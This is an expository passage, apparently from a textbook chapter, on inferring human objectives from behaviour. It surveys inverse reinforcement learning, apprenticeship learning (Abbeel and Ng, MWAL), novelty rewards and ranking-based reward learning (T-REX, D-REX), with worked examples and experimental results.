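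When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and a reward function. By this measure, some useless explanations are very simple. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person's only desire at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing. Each adds only a few lines to a program that reproduces the behaviour.

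A realistic account of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it has to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates these people's tastes from their errors would need to include such facts. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a realistic account produces another account of almost exactly the same length.

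Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about the mirror image for any programming language that can express a reversal briefly. They only conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and support this with qualitative arguments. The mirror-image result is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish a person's objective from its opposite.

They also give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting with great confidence, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win. Alice calls the bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. These objectives are opposites, but both lead her to call. Most people could tell which one she has by watching her play on other evenings, but only because they already assume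 a good deal about how people pursue what they want.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano describes an "easy" version of the problem, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to produce a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this an open problem. Better prediction cannot solve it, because predicting the person perfectly only lets the learner imitate them perfectly. To exceed its teacher, the learner needs a model of the person's errors, which determines what behaviour it should discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

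Christiano accepts that a simple error model may be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one point to another, but he doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

### Assuming competence, and learning the biases

People guess one another's aims all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a learner needs some too. The most obvious is that β is positive, meaning that people tend to act in favour of what they want, which rules out the mirror image in which they want the opposite and act against it.

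*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the teacher does not choose as the model assumes, inverse reinforcement learning still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the teacher's. More recordings then make the learner more certain of a wrong answer. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also describes the usual methods as brittle, citing earlier work that found the problem in continuous control tasks too.

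Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner can learn demonstrators' biases from data. They simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was flawless. Of the other five, one gave in to nearby temptations, one took long detours to avoid temptation, one looked only a few moves ahead, one overestimated the risk of slipping off course, and one underestimated it. Each demonstrator also had a noisy version, which made twelve. The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning perfectly with it and measuring what share of the best possible true reward the plan earned.

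| How the learner treated the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed flawless | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned the biases from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned biases and rewards together, starting from a near-flawless planner | 86.4% |
| The same, without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped only when the learner was given known rewards or began by assuming the demonstrator was competent. Without either, it learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted and scored close to zero, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. Yet when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, this learner predicted 72% of the flawless demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the learner that began from a near-flawless planner.

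Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning biases is small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which can only approximate planning. With a flawless demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact planner also did better with all five noise-free biased demonstrators, probably because their routes still ended at the most valuable square, and a learner can score well by finding that square. But its score fell below 9% when the otherwise flawless demonstrator made random mistakes. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 72%, well below the learned planners, so the conclusion holds for consistent demonstrators but not for most of the noisy ones. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may have biases that the simulations didn't include.

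### Evidence beyond ordinary behaviour

Tasks with known rewards can replace some assumptions about how people plan. If an engineer tells a driver exactly what to aim for on some trips, the driver's failures on those trips are plainly mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes training a model on many such examples to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit theory of planning. This approach still assumes that people err in similar ways when the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

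When the learner knows a person's bias, imperfect behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards of unequal size. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one the person values more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner can also infer what someone was trying to do from a failed attempt. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues do this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by modelling people as planners who search for a while, act, and then plan again.

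A learner can also act and wait for objections. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that performs a series of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration whenever its poor performance surprises them. In the delivery task, the van would take the lane, the driver would object, and the next recording would show the way round. The learner would then have evidence about places the driver never went, but only after the van had driven past the school at least once.

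An *assistance game*, a setup researchers have studied since 2016, can give a machine evidence about a person's preferences before it makes a mistake. The person and the machine work together, and the person's reward function scores them both, but only the person knows what it is. The person may then do best by teaching. Suppose the driver drives up to the lane, turns round in full view and takes the long way, which needs six moves. That trip returns 1.81 points instead of 4.58, a loss of 2.77. If it stops the machine from driving past the school, it saves 2.88 points on every later trip, so one later trip is enough to make up the loss. A learner that assumed the driver was simply driving as well as he could would misinterpret the trip.

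The machine can also benefit from asking the driver whether the lane is acceptable. If the lane is equally likely to be worth 6.20 points or 1.70, taking it without asking is worth 3.95 on average, less than the 4.58 for the usual route. If the machine asks first, it can take the lane only when the driver finds it acceptable and use the usual route otherwise, for an average of 5.39. Asking is worthwhile if the interruption takes less than 0.81 points from the driver.

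Assistance games also need a model of the person, including how the person teaches. If a driver turned round because he had forgotten a parcel, the machine would draw a false conclusion about the lane. The game also allows for a person who systematically teaches the opposite of what he wants, so it needs the same assumption of basic competence. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a further problem for learners in general, which remains even when the model is correct. When people fall short of their own objective, a machine that knows the objective can raise their score by taking decisions away from them. This counts as a gain unless the reward function gives some weight to people's wish to decide for themselves.

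## Matching or beating the teacher when the reward is unknown

A learner can do as well as its teacher without working out which of the possible rewards the teacher has. Abbeel and Ng showed how in 2004, for cases where the reward is a weighted sum of *features* that an engineer can list and measure. A driver's features might include being in the right lane, being off the road and touching another car. The engineer knows the features but not the weights. In symbols,

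R*(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

where φ₁(s) to φ_k(s) are the k features of state s, each between 0 and 1, and w₁ to w_k are the teacher's weights. A weight is negative if the teacher dislikes the feature. Ignoring signs, the weights add up to at most 1, which settles the scale.

### Matching totals instead of rewards

If the reward in each state is a weighted sum, so is the return of a whole run. Abbeel and Ng define the *feature expectations* of a policy π as

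μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are k numbers, each the average discounted total of one feature when the car follows the policy. The expected return is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by the teacher's weight for that feature, or J(π) = w*·μ(π). Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same return under every set of weights, even if they drive the car very differently.

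Nearly equal totals give nearly equal returns. Write μ_T for the teacher's feature expectations, and suppose that a learner's policy comes within a distance ε of them. Then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_T| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_T‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote Euclidean length. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a weighted sum of differences can't exceed the length of the weights times the length of the differences. The second step holds because the length of w* is at most 1. The left side is a difference in return under an unknown reward, but the learner can bound it by matching k measurable totals. The bound holds even though no number of recordings can remove the ambiguity of rewards.

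Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a policy with the right totals by alternating between guessing a reward and planning for it.

1. Estimate the teacher's feature expectations by averaging over the recordings. Pick any starting policy and calculate its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
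4. Otherwise, plan the best policy for the guessed weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

After stopping, the program looks for the mixture of policies on the list whose totals are closest to the teacher's. To follow a mixture, it picks one policy at random at the start of a run and uses it until the end, so the mixture's totals are a weighted average of its members' totals. The algorithm must be given a model of how each action changes the state, which it needs for the planning step.

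Step 2 requires a solver of the kind used for support vector machines, which separate two sets of points by the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the *projection method*, which tracks a single point, the best mixture so far. After each new policy, the program draws a line from that point to the new policy's totals and moves the point to the place on the line closest to the teacher's totals. The difference between the teacher's totals and this point becomes the next guess at the weights.

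For example, suppose the teacher scores (0.5, 0.5) on two features, with totals rescaled so that 1 is the maximum. The starting policy scores (0, 0), so the first guess weights both features equally. Suppose planning for this guess yields a policy scoring (0.9, 0.3). The nearest point to the teacher on the line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.3) is (0.6, 0.2), which leaves a gap of (−0.1, 0.3). The next guess therefore penalises the first feature, even though the teacher may like it, because the learner now scores higher on it than the teacher. Each guess serves to correct the learner's behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng stress that none need resemble the teacher's reward.

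### How many rounds and demonstrations

The first of Abbeel and Ng's two theorems says that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

The proof tracks the gap between the best mixture and the teacher. The new policy is optimal for the guessed weights, so it scores at least as high as the teacher on those weights. The line from the old mixture to the new policy must therefore pass closer to the teacher than the old mixture did. Until the gap falls to ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²).

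The second theorem allows for the fact that the learner sees only m recordings and has to estimate the teacher's totals from them. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner's return is no more than ε below the teacher's if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

This comes from applying a standard bound on how far an average of m samples can differ from the true mean to every feature at once. Neither formula depends on the number of states, so a learner can match its teacher on a very large map if a few features capture what the teacher cares about.

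The constants in these bounds are large, however. With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, and a 5% risk of failure, the second theorem's guarantee requires about 19,000 demonstrations, and the proof of the first gives an upper bound of about 11,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments, which had 15 features, used one demonstration and 30 rounds. The theorems describe the worst case and do not explain why so few demonstrations and rounds were enough.

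Both theorems also assume that the features capture the whole reward. If they miss part of it, the learner may lose an additional amount proportional to the largest value of that part. A delivery van whose features record only the number of moves and whether it arrives could match its driver on both and still drive past the school.

### A grid and five styles of driving

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, with one feature for each block. Each block had a 10% chance of having a reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the learner in a random direction. The teacher was a program that acted optimally. With only a few demonstrations, the learner came close to the teacher's performance. A rule that copied the teacher in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations to do as well. Two simpler rules, which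 used the teacher's action frequencies or its most common action in each block, never reached the teacher's level. The learner needed even fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it which blocks had rewards but not how large they were.

The comparison favours the algorithm because, unlike the copying rules, it could plan with an exact model of the grid. The researchers also scored the algorithm by the best policy on its list, which they could identify because they knew the true reward. The teacher was optimal, so no learner could have outperformed it.

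The driving experiments used a simulated highway on which the learner's car travelled at a fixed 56 mph, faster than all the other traffic. It could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side, and leaving the road was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. For each of the five two-minute demonstrations, the researchers looked through the policies after 30 rounds and selected one. A value of 1 in the table would mean all of the time.

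| Style | Collisions: teacher, learner | Position: teacher, learner |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000, 0.000 | Right lane: 0.60, 0.60 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117, 0.133 | Right lane: 0.47, 0.58 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000, 0.000 | Right lane: 0.71, 0.74 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060, 0.057 | Off the road, right: 0.71, 0.73 |
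| Middle lane, ignoring cars | 0.060, 0.054 | Middle lane: 1.00, 1.00 |

The match is close except in the second row, where the learner spent more time in the right lane than its teacher. The weights also look sensible, although no theorem guarantees this. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful driver and +0.234 for the one who hit cars on purpose. For the driver who ignored other cars, it was only 0.009, compared with 0.813 for the middle lane.

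Sensible weights may be partly luck. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, ran the algorithm on a 16-by-16 grid where even rows were worth more than odd ones. The optimal route gave no sign of this difference, and the weights that the algorithm produced varied a good deal because of its random starting policy. (The paper dates from 2011, when a conference rejected it, and Castro posted it almost unchanged, so it is light evidence.)

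### Almost as good, and almost as bad

Return to the teacher who scores (0.5, 0.5) and the starting policy that scores (0, 0), but suppose that planning for equal weights now finds a policy that scores (0.8, 0.8). Both features are good ones, so the learner has found a policy that beats its teacher on everything that matters. The algorithm does not use it as it stands. The line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.8) runs straight through the teacher's point, so the program stops and mixes the two policies to land there:

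0.625 × (0.8, 0.8) + 0.375 × (0, 0) = (0.5, 0.5)

The learner performs better than its teacher's average on five of every eight runs, and on the other three it follows a useless policy to lower its own average.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) pointed out that this guarantee limits how far the learner's performance can differ from the teacher's in either direction. It ensures that the learner does almost as well as the teacher "but also almost as badly", so a poor teacher produces a similarly poor learner.

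The reason for the caution is that Abbeel and Ng allow negative weights, and the algorithm has no information about which features are good. If the teacher disliked both features equally, the (0.8, 0.8) policy would return −0.8 and the teacher −0.5. The mixture matches the teacher's return whether the teacher likes or dislikes the features. A flawless teacher would have stopped at (0.5, 0.5) only if the two weights cancelled out, in which case all three policies would be worth the same. So any gain here depends on the teacher having fallen short, and the totals are consistent with an error in either direction.

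Christiano draws a stronger conclusion in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an Arbital essay that compares the algorithm with his own proposal. He calls the algorithm direct imitation, which "will never achieve a higher performance than the expert" and will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure. On his reading, the guessed reward is a classifier that distinguishes the teacher's behaviour from the learner's, and each new policy is an attempt to make the two indistinguishable.

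The final mixture matches the teacher's performance to within ε. Abbeel and Ng also describe another way to finish, in which the designer tests the policies the algorithm has found and picks one. Whatever the true weights are, at least one of these policies does at most ε worse than the teacher. With k features, the designer has to examine at most k + 1 policies, which makes 16 for the driving simulator. In the example there are two, and anyone who watches both will choose the one that scores (0.8, 0.8). The mathematics does not limit that policy to the teacher's level.

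Better policies should be common on these lists when the teacher is mediocre. The mixture's return is an average of its members' returns and is within ε of the teacher's. Unless all the members are equally good, at least one must beat the average. The algorithm can't identify which one, because that depends on the unknown weights. The designer supplies the missing knowledge by judging the policies, and methods based on rankings collect such judgements systematically.

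Christiano's "never" is therefore too strong for the procedure as Abbeel and Ng describe it, though it holds for the automated part. Their experiments provide little evidence that the designer's choice works, because in the driving tests they wanted a policy that resembled the demonstration rather than improved on it.

Christiano still sees a place for imitation despite this limit. He argues that people can use AI systems when they demonstrate a task, so the standard that a learner has to match can rise far beyond what people do unaided. He worries more that copying someone may be harder than doing the job another way. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learning program cannot do. The classifier may learn to identify human players by the stars they collect. A program trained on that reward tries to collect stars and scores very few points, even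 if it could have matched the person's score by other means. Abbeel and Ng's proofs exclude this case by assuming that the planner always finds the best policy, which is at least as good as the teacher's on any reward. Christiano suggests that the person look at what the classifier has learned and stop collecting stars.

### Planning for the worst reward

Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by also asking the engineer for the sign of each weight. The engineer has to define every feature so that more of it is never worse, for example by counting moments without a collision instead of collisions. The weights are then zero or positive, and they add up to 1, but the learner still doesn't know how much each feature matters.

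With this restriction, it can aim for the largest lead over the teacher that is safe under every remaining reward:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_T]

Here ψ is a mixture of policies. The formula describes a game against an imaginary opponent, who sees the learner's mixture and then chooses the weights that make it compare worst with the teacher. The learner's overall lead over the teacher is a weighted average of its leads on the individual features, so the opponent can do best by putting all the weight on a feature where the lead is smallest. Therefore v* is the largest lead the learner can hold on all features at once.

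In the example, the (0.8, 0.8) policy beats the teacher by 0.3 on both features, so its advantage is 0.3 whatever the opponent does. Adding any share of the useless policy would reduce that advantage, so the learner uses the better policy on every run.

The value v* can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game is the same whichever side commits first. If the opponent had to announce the weights first, the learner could plan the best policy for those weights, which would do at least as well as the teacher. The learner can therefore find a mixture that is no worse than the teacher under any permitted weights.

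A realistic task has too many policies for a program to solve the game by listing them all, so Syed and Schapire use Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), an algorithm that runs for a fixed number of rounds, n.

1. Give all features equal weight.
2. Plan the best policy for the current weights and calculate its feature expectations.
3. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power Gᵢ, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
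4. Return to step 2. After n rounds, mix all n policies in equal shares.

The two quantities in step 3 are

β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / n)) and Gᵢ = ((1 − γ) × (learner's total − teacher's total) + 2) / 4

Since β is less than 1, every weight shrinks, but the weights shrink most on features where the learner is furthest ahead. Rescaling then shifts weight to the features where the learner lags, so those features count more in choosing the next policy.

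The simple example has only one good policy, so the weights never change. Suppose instead that the features are speed and safety, that the teacher again scores (0.5, 0.5), and that the planner can choose between a fast policy, (1.0, 0.3), and a careful one, (0.3, 1.0). The two tie under equal weights, so suppose the planner picks the fast one first. The learner then leads the teacher by 0.5 on speed and trails by 0.2 on safety. With 100 rounds, β is about 0.895, and the weights move from 50:50 to about 49.5:50.5. The careful policy is now the better choice, and picking it in the next round restores equal weights. After 100 rounds, each policy makes up half of the mixture. The mixture averages (0.65, 0.65), which beats the teacher by 0.15 on both features, whereas either policy alone would have lost to the teacher under some permitted weights.

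The theorem for MWAL says that, with enough rounds and demonstrations,

learner's return ≥ teacher's return + v* − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is one-sided, because it has no upper limit. The required number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection method, which matters when there are many features. The required number of demonstrations is lower too, though Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis would lower it for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

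Like the earlier algorithm, MWAL needs a model of how actions change the state. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates this model from the demonstrations. It uses the estimate only for actions the teacher took often, and assumes all others lead to a dead end. This is prudent, but it would rule out a short cut the teacher never tried.

### Where the gain comes from

The experiments used a three-lane highway simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions, and staying off the grass. One teacher drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

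| Teacher and learner | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast teacher | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad teacher | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL without a teacher | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both teachers exactly, faults included. MWAL more than halved the fast teacher's collisions and eliminated the bad teacher's.

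The last row uses no demonstrations. Syed and Schapire replaced the teacher's totals with zeros, so the learner planned for the worst permitted reward in absolute terms. On these three measures, the result is the same as with the bad teacher, so watching that teacher added nothing to what the engineer had already stated, that speed is good and that collisions and grass are bad.

The fast teacher still influenced the learner, which drove faster than it would have without a teacher and had some collisions as a result. Demonstrations give MWAL information about how to trade one good thing against another. In the speed and safety example, a teacher who scored (0.7, 0.3) would shift the mixture from half fast to about 79% fast, with an average score of (0.85, 0.45). The learner would beat the teacher by 0.15 on both features, as before, but would favour speed because the teacher did.

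However, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement over the fast teacher. That teacher already had the highest possible score for speed, so no learner could beat it on every feature, and v* is zero. The fall in collisions came from the planning step. MWAL never reduces a weight to zero, so each policy was planned with some reward for avoiding other cars as well as for driving fast. The learner is therefore better than the teacher under any reward that gives collisions some weight, and no worse if only speed counts.

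Neither result is clearly an improvement by the teachers' own objectives, since one teacher was indifferent to collisions and the other wanted them. Syed and Schapire assume that the true reward agrees with the signs the engineer chose, so the engineer's objective replaces part of the teacher's.

Syed and Schapire show what happens when the engineer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad. The list can then include both the feature and its negation. In the original example, the teacher now scores (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and the better policy scores (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8). The policy leads by 0.3 on the original features but trails by 0.3 on their negations, so the opponent puts all the weight on a negated feature and the learner scores below the teacher. Any departure from the teacher's totals that raises the score on a feature lowers the score on its negation by the same amount, and vice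 versa. The safest choice is the mixture that matches the teacher's totals exactly, 62.5% of one policy and 37.5% of the other, so v* is zero and MWAL is again a method of imitation.

Even one such pair reduces the guaranteed gain to zero, because the opponent can always concentrate on it. The learner may still improve on the other features if it can match the teacher on the doubtful one at the same time. In the example it cannot, because both features rise and fall together.

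Junca and Leiva propose that an engineer could also supply a rough guess at the whole objective. They tested this on a shop that decides each period how much stock to order, with room for 15 units and an average demand of 10. The best policy always restocks to 14. Their simulated teacher behaved as if storage cost 16 times its true price and kept too little stock. With a rough guess at the costs, the learner recovered the best policy except at the five highest stock levels, where its orders of one or two units differed from the best ones.

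In a further test, the researchers gave the learner the true costs as its guess and varied how much influence the guess had. The guess clearly improved the estimate of the costs. But the learner beat the teacher at every setting, including the one where the guess had no influence, so the experiment doesn't establish that prior knowledge produced the gain over the teacher.

### Rewarding novelty

A learner can also go beyond its teacher if the designer rewards it for exploring. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, call their version Imitation Learning with Double Exploration, or ILDE. It adds up three rewards:

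- *Resemblance.* A classifier learns to tell the demonstration from the learner's own play, and the learner earns more when its play looks like the demonstration.
- *Novelty.* A model learns from the demonstration to predict what happens next, and the learner earns more where the prediction is wrong.
- *Spread.* The learner earns more for reaching situations unlike the others in its recent play.

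The novelty reward encourages the learner to depart from the teacher's behaviour, so the best policy for the combined reward differs from the teacher's. The researchers conjecture that this policy also beats the teacher on the true reward, but they don't prove it. They prove only that an idealised version of the algorithm approaches this policy, and they note that the proof does not cover the version they ran.

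That version played six Atari video games. The teacher was a program that had practised each game for 10 million steps with access to the score. The learner saw only the first tenth, or a similar length, of the teacher's play before it lost a life, which is about 70 steps in Beam Rider and 12 in Star Gunner. The learner then practised for 50 million steps without seeing the score. On average, it scored 5.33 times as much as its teacher. Zhao and colleagues also trained learners with some of the rewards missing.

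| Rewards used | Average score (teacher = 1) | Games in which the learner beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Resemblance and spread | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Resemblance and novelty | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Novelty and spread | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| Novelty | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Novelty accounts for most of the gain. Without it, learners fell below the teacher on average, while dropping resemblance lowered scores much less. The demonstration still had some influence on learners that used novelty alone, because it determined what counted as novel. But when the demonstration is 12 steps of Star Gunner, almost everything counts as novel. A heavier weight on novelty is not always better. In Beam Rider, the full method scored 8,973 with a heavy weight and 12,600 with a tenth of that weight.

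Some individual results are uncertain. In Star Gunner the learner averaged 25,361 points against the teacher's 22,495, but its ten training runs differed so much that the gap could easily be chance. Its scores varied far less in Beam Rider and Demon Attack, where it averaged about six times and seven times the teacher's score. These large gains were over a program with a fifth of the learner's practice, not a skilled person.

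Zhao and colleagues state that their method assumes a task in which seeking novelty is part of doing well. Many video games fit this assumption, since a player who survives and makes progress keeps seeing new things. On four simulated robot tasks, the advantage was smaller. For a walking robot, the full method scored 998 and the novelty reward alone scored 997. The researchers suggest that their novelty reward suits games better, and that the method may not work only by extending the teacher's intention.

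In the delivery task, a novelty reward would send the van down the lane the driver never takes, whether the driver had overlooked a shortcut or was avoiding a school.

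## Learning an objective from rankings and comparisons

The driver could settle the question of the lane just by watching a trip through it and a trip by the usual route, and saying which he prefers. Such judgements also show a learner what counts as an improvement, which demonstrations don't show if the learner assumes they are all good.

Suppose the recordings contain trips of eight, six and four moves. A learner that assumes all three are good may conclude that the driver doesn't mind how long a trip takes. If the driver ranks the trips from shortest to longest, with the shortest as the best, the learner can infer that fewer moves are better. A three-move trip should then be better still, even though none was recorded. The same inference works if the best recorded trip takes six moves, so the teacher doesn't have to be good, as long as some of his attempts are better than others.

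A single strict ranking also rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration. Brown and colleagues prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a complete ranking of the possible policies narrows the candidate weights at least as much as knowing the best policy does, and can narrow them further. Each comparison excludes the weights that would favour the lower-ranked option. If each comparison excluded a random half of the candidates, seven would exclude about 99% of them. Real comparisons overlap much more in what they exclude. Ranking the three trips takes three comparisons, but all of them concern the number of moves, not the school.

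### Turning choices into rewards

To use comparisons, a learner needs a formula that connects them to rewards. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(teacher prefers run A to run B) = exp(J(A)) / (exp(J(A)) + exp(J(B)))

Here J(A) is the estimated return of run A, usually without discounting. If the returns are 5 and 3, the teacher prefers the first run with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. This is the noisily rational model again, with β set to 1 and whole runs in place of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

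The estimated rewards come from a *reward model*, usually a neural network, which takes in a state and gives out a number. During training, a program adds up these numbers along each run, calculates the probability of the teacher's choice, and computes a loss:

loss = −log P(the choice the teacher made)

With returns of 5 and 3, the loss is 0.13 if the teacher preferred the first run and 2.13 if the teacher preferred the second. The program adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. The gradient of the loss with respect to the two returns is about seven times as large for a choice the model gave a 12% probability as for one it gave 88%.

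Only the difference between the returns matters, so comparisons of equally long runs cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. Such a constant matters in tasks that can end, such as the delivery task. The problem did not arise in Christiano and colleagues' tests because they had removed all early endings, which could have given the learner hints about the goal.

### Learning from twelve ranked games

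*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used this loss in a method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation).

1. The teacher ranks a set of recorded runs from worst to best. The recordings need to show states but not actions.
2. A program repeatedly picks two runs, cuts a stretch of equal length from each, and labels the stretch from the higher-ranked run as better.
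3. The program trains a reward model on these labelled pairs.
4. A learner practises the task by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the rewards. The teacher takes no further part.

Step 2 turns a dozen runs into thousands of examples. Some of the labels are wrong, because a good run can contain a bad stretch.

The demonstrations in the main experiments came from programs. The researchers trained a program on the true score of each Atari video game, saved copies of it while it was still improving, and recorded the copies playing. They ranked the 12 recordings by true score, which gives 66 pairwise comparisons, and hid the score from the reward model. The experiments therefore test whether a learner can extrapolate from weak play when the ranking is correct.

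In the table below, the T-REX scores are averages for the best of three training runs. The last column gives the scores from an expert human tester's best games, which a separate study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), used as demonstrations.

| Game | Best ranked demonstration | T-REX | Expert tester's best game |
|---|---|---|---|
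| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 19,844 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 79 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 803 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 99,450 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 101,120 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | none |

T-REX outscored its best demonstration in seven of the eight games, by a factor of about seven in Breakout and Enduro. But its teachers were very weak, and it beat the expert tester only in Breakout.

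The learner sometimes scored highly even when its reward model was inaccurate. In Q*bert, the model's estimates predicted true scores poorly, but the learner found a repeatable way to score by making an enemy jump off the edge, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the model gave higher rewards to long games with no clear winner. The method failed completely in Hero, where a player must get through a maze while pursuing several goals.

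The researchers also tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to run as far as possible. The two-legged HalfCheetah covered a distance of 143.4, compared with 89.9 for the best demonstration and 199.1 for a program trained on the true reward. When the demonstrations included only the nine worst runs, in which the robot crawled, the learner covered 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best of those runs. It crawled faster than its teacher but never got up to run. The four-legged Ant, whose reward model tracked the true reward less closely, covered only 7.3 in the harder of its two tests, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

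Two smaller tests involved people. In the first, human novices played the demonstration games, which were still ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in Space Invaders, Video Pinball and Q*bert, averaging 6,869 points against 875 in Q*bert. It lost in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, both maze games. In the second test, crowd workers watched pairs of the programs' games and picked the better one. Their majority verdicts were often wrong, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It more than doubled the best demonstration's score in Beam Rider, where only 63% of the verdicts were right, but scored almost nothing in Enduro, where 59% were right.

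### Rankings without a judge

A learner can sometimes get a ranking without asking anyone. Brown, Goo and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations by date instead of score, assuming that a program's later attempts were better. The HalfCheetah robot then covered a distance of 154.7, slightly more than with the true ranking, though the results varied widely between runs.

In a second paper, Brown and colleagues generated rankings from unranked demonstrations. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), first clones the teacher's policy. It then runs the clone with different amounts of noise, replacing a set share of its actions with random ones, and ranks runs with less noise above runs with more. T-REX then learns a reward function from these rankings and trains a policy to maximize it. For the Atari games, they used ten demonstrations and five noise levels, from 2% to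 100%, and recorded 20 games at each level.

D-REX assumes that the clone plays much better than chance and that more noise makes it play worse. Both assumptions held in the tests. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. It scored 973 against the demonstration's 188 on HalfCheetah and 248 against 134 in Enduro, but lost in Pong, with −9.5 against 14. Its 22,544 points in Q*bert came from a known loophole that gives a player almost unlimited points. To check whether the reward model had learned only to reward survival, the researchers tested a program that earned one point for every step it survived. It did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

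Ranking runs by noise can reveal a teacher's random slips, but it does little to reveal a mistake the teacher makes every time. In the delivery task, the clone would avoid the lane, so the van would enter it mainly in noisy runs. The reward model would then probably give trips through the lane a lower reward, even if the driver had never noticed the lane.

### Teachers of unequal skill

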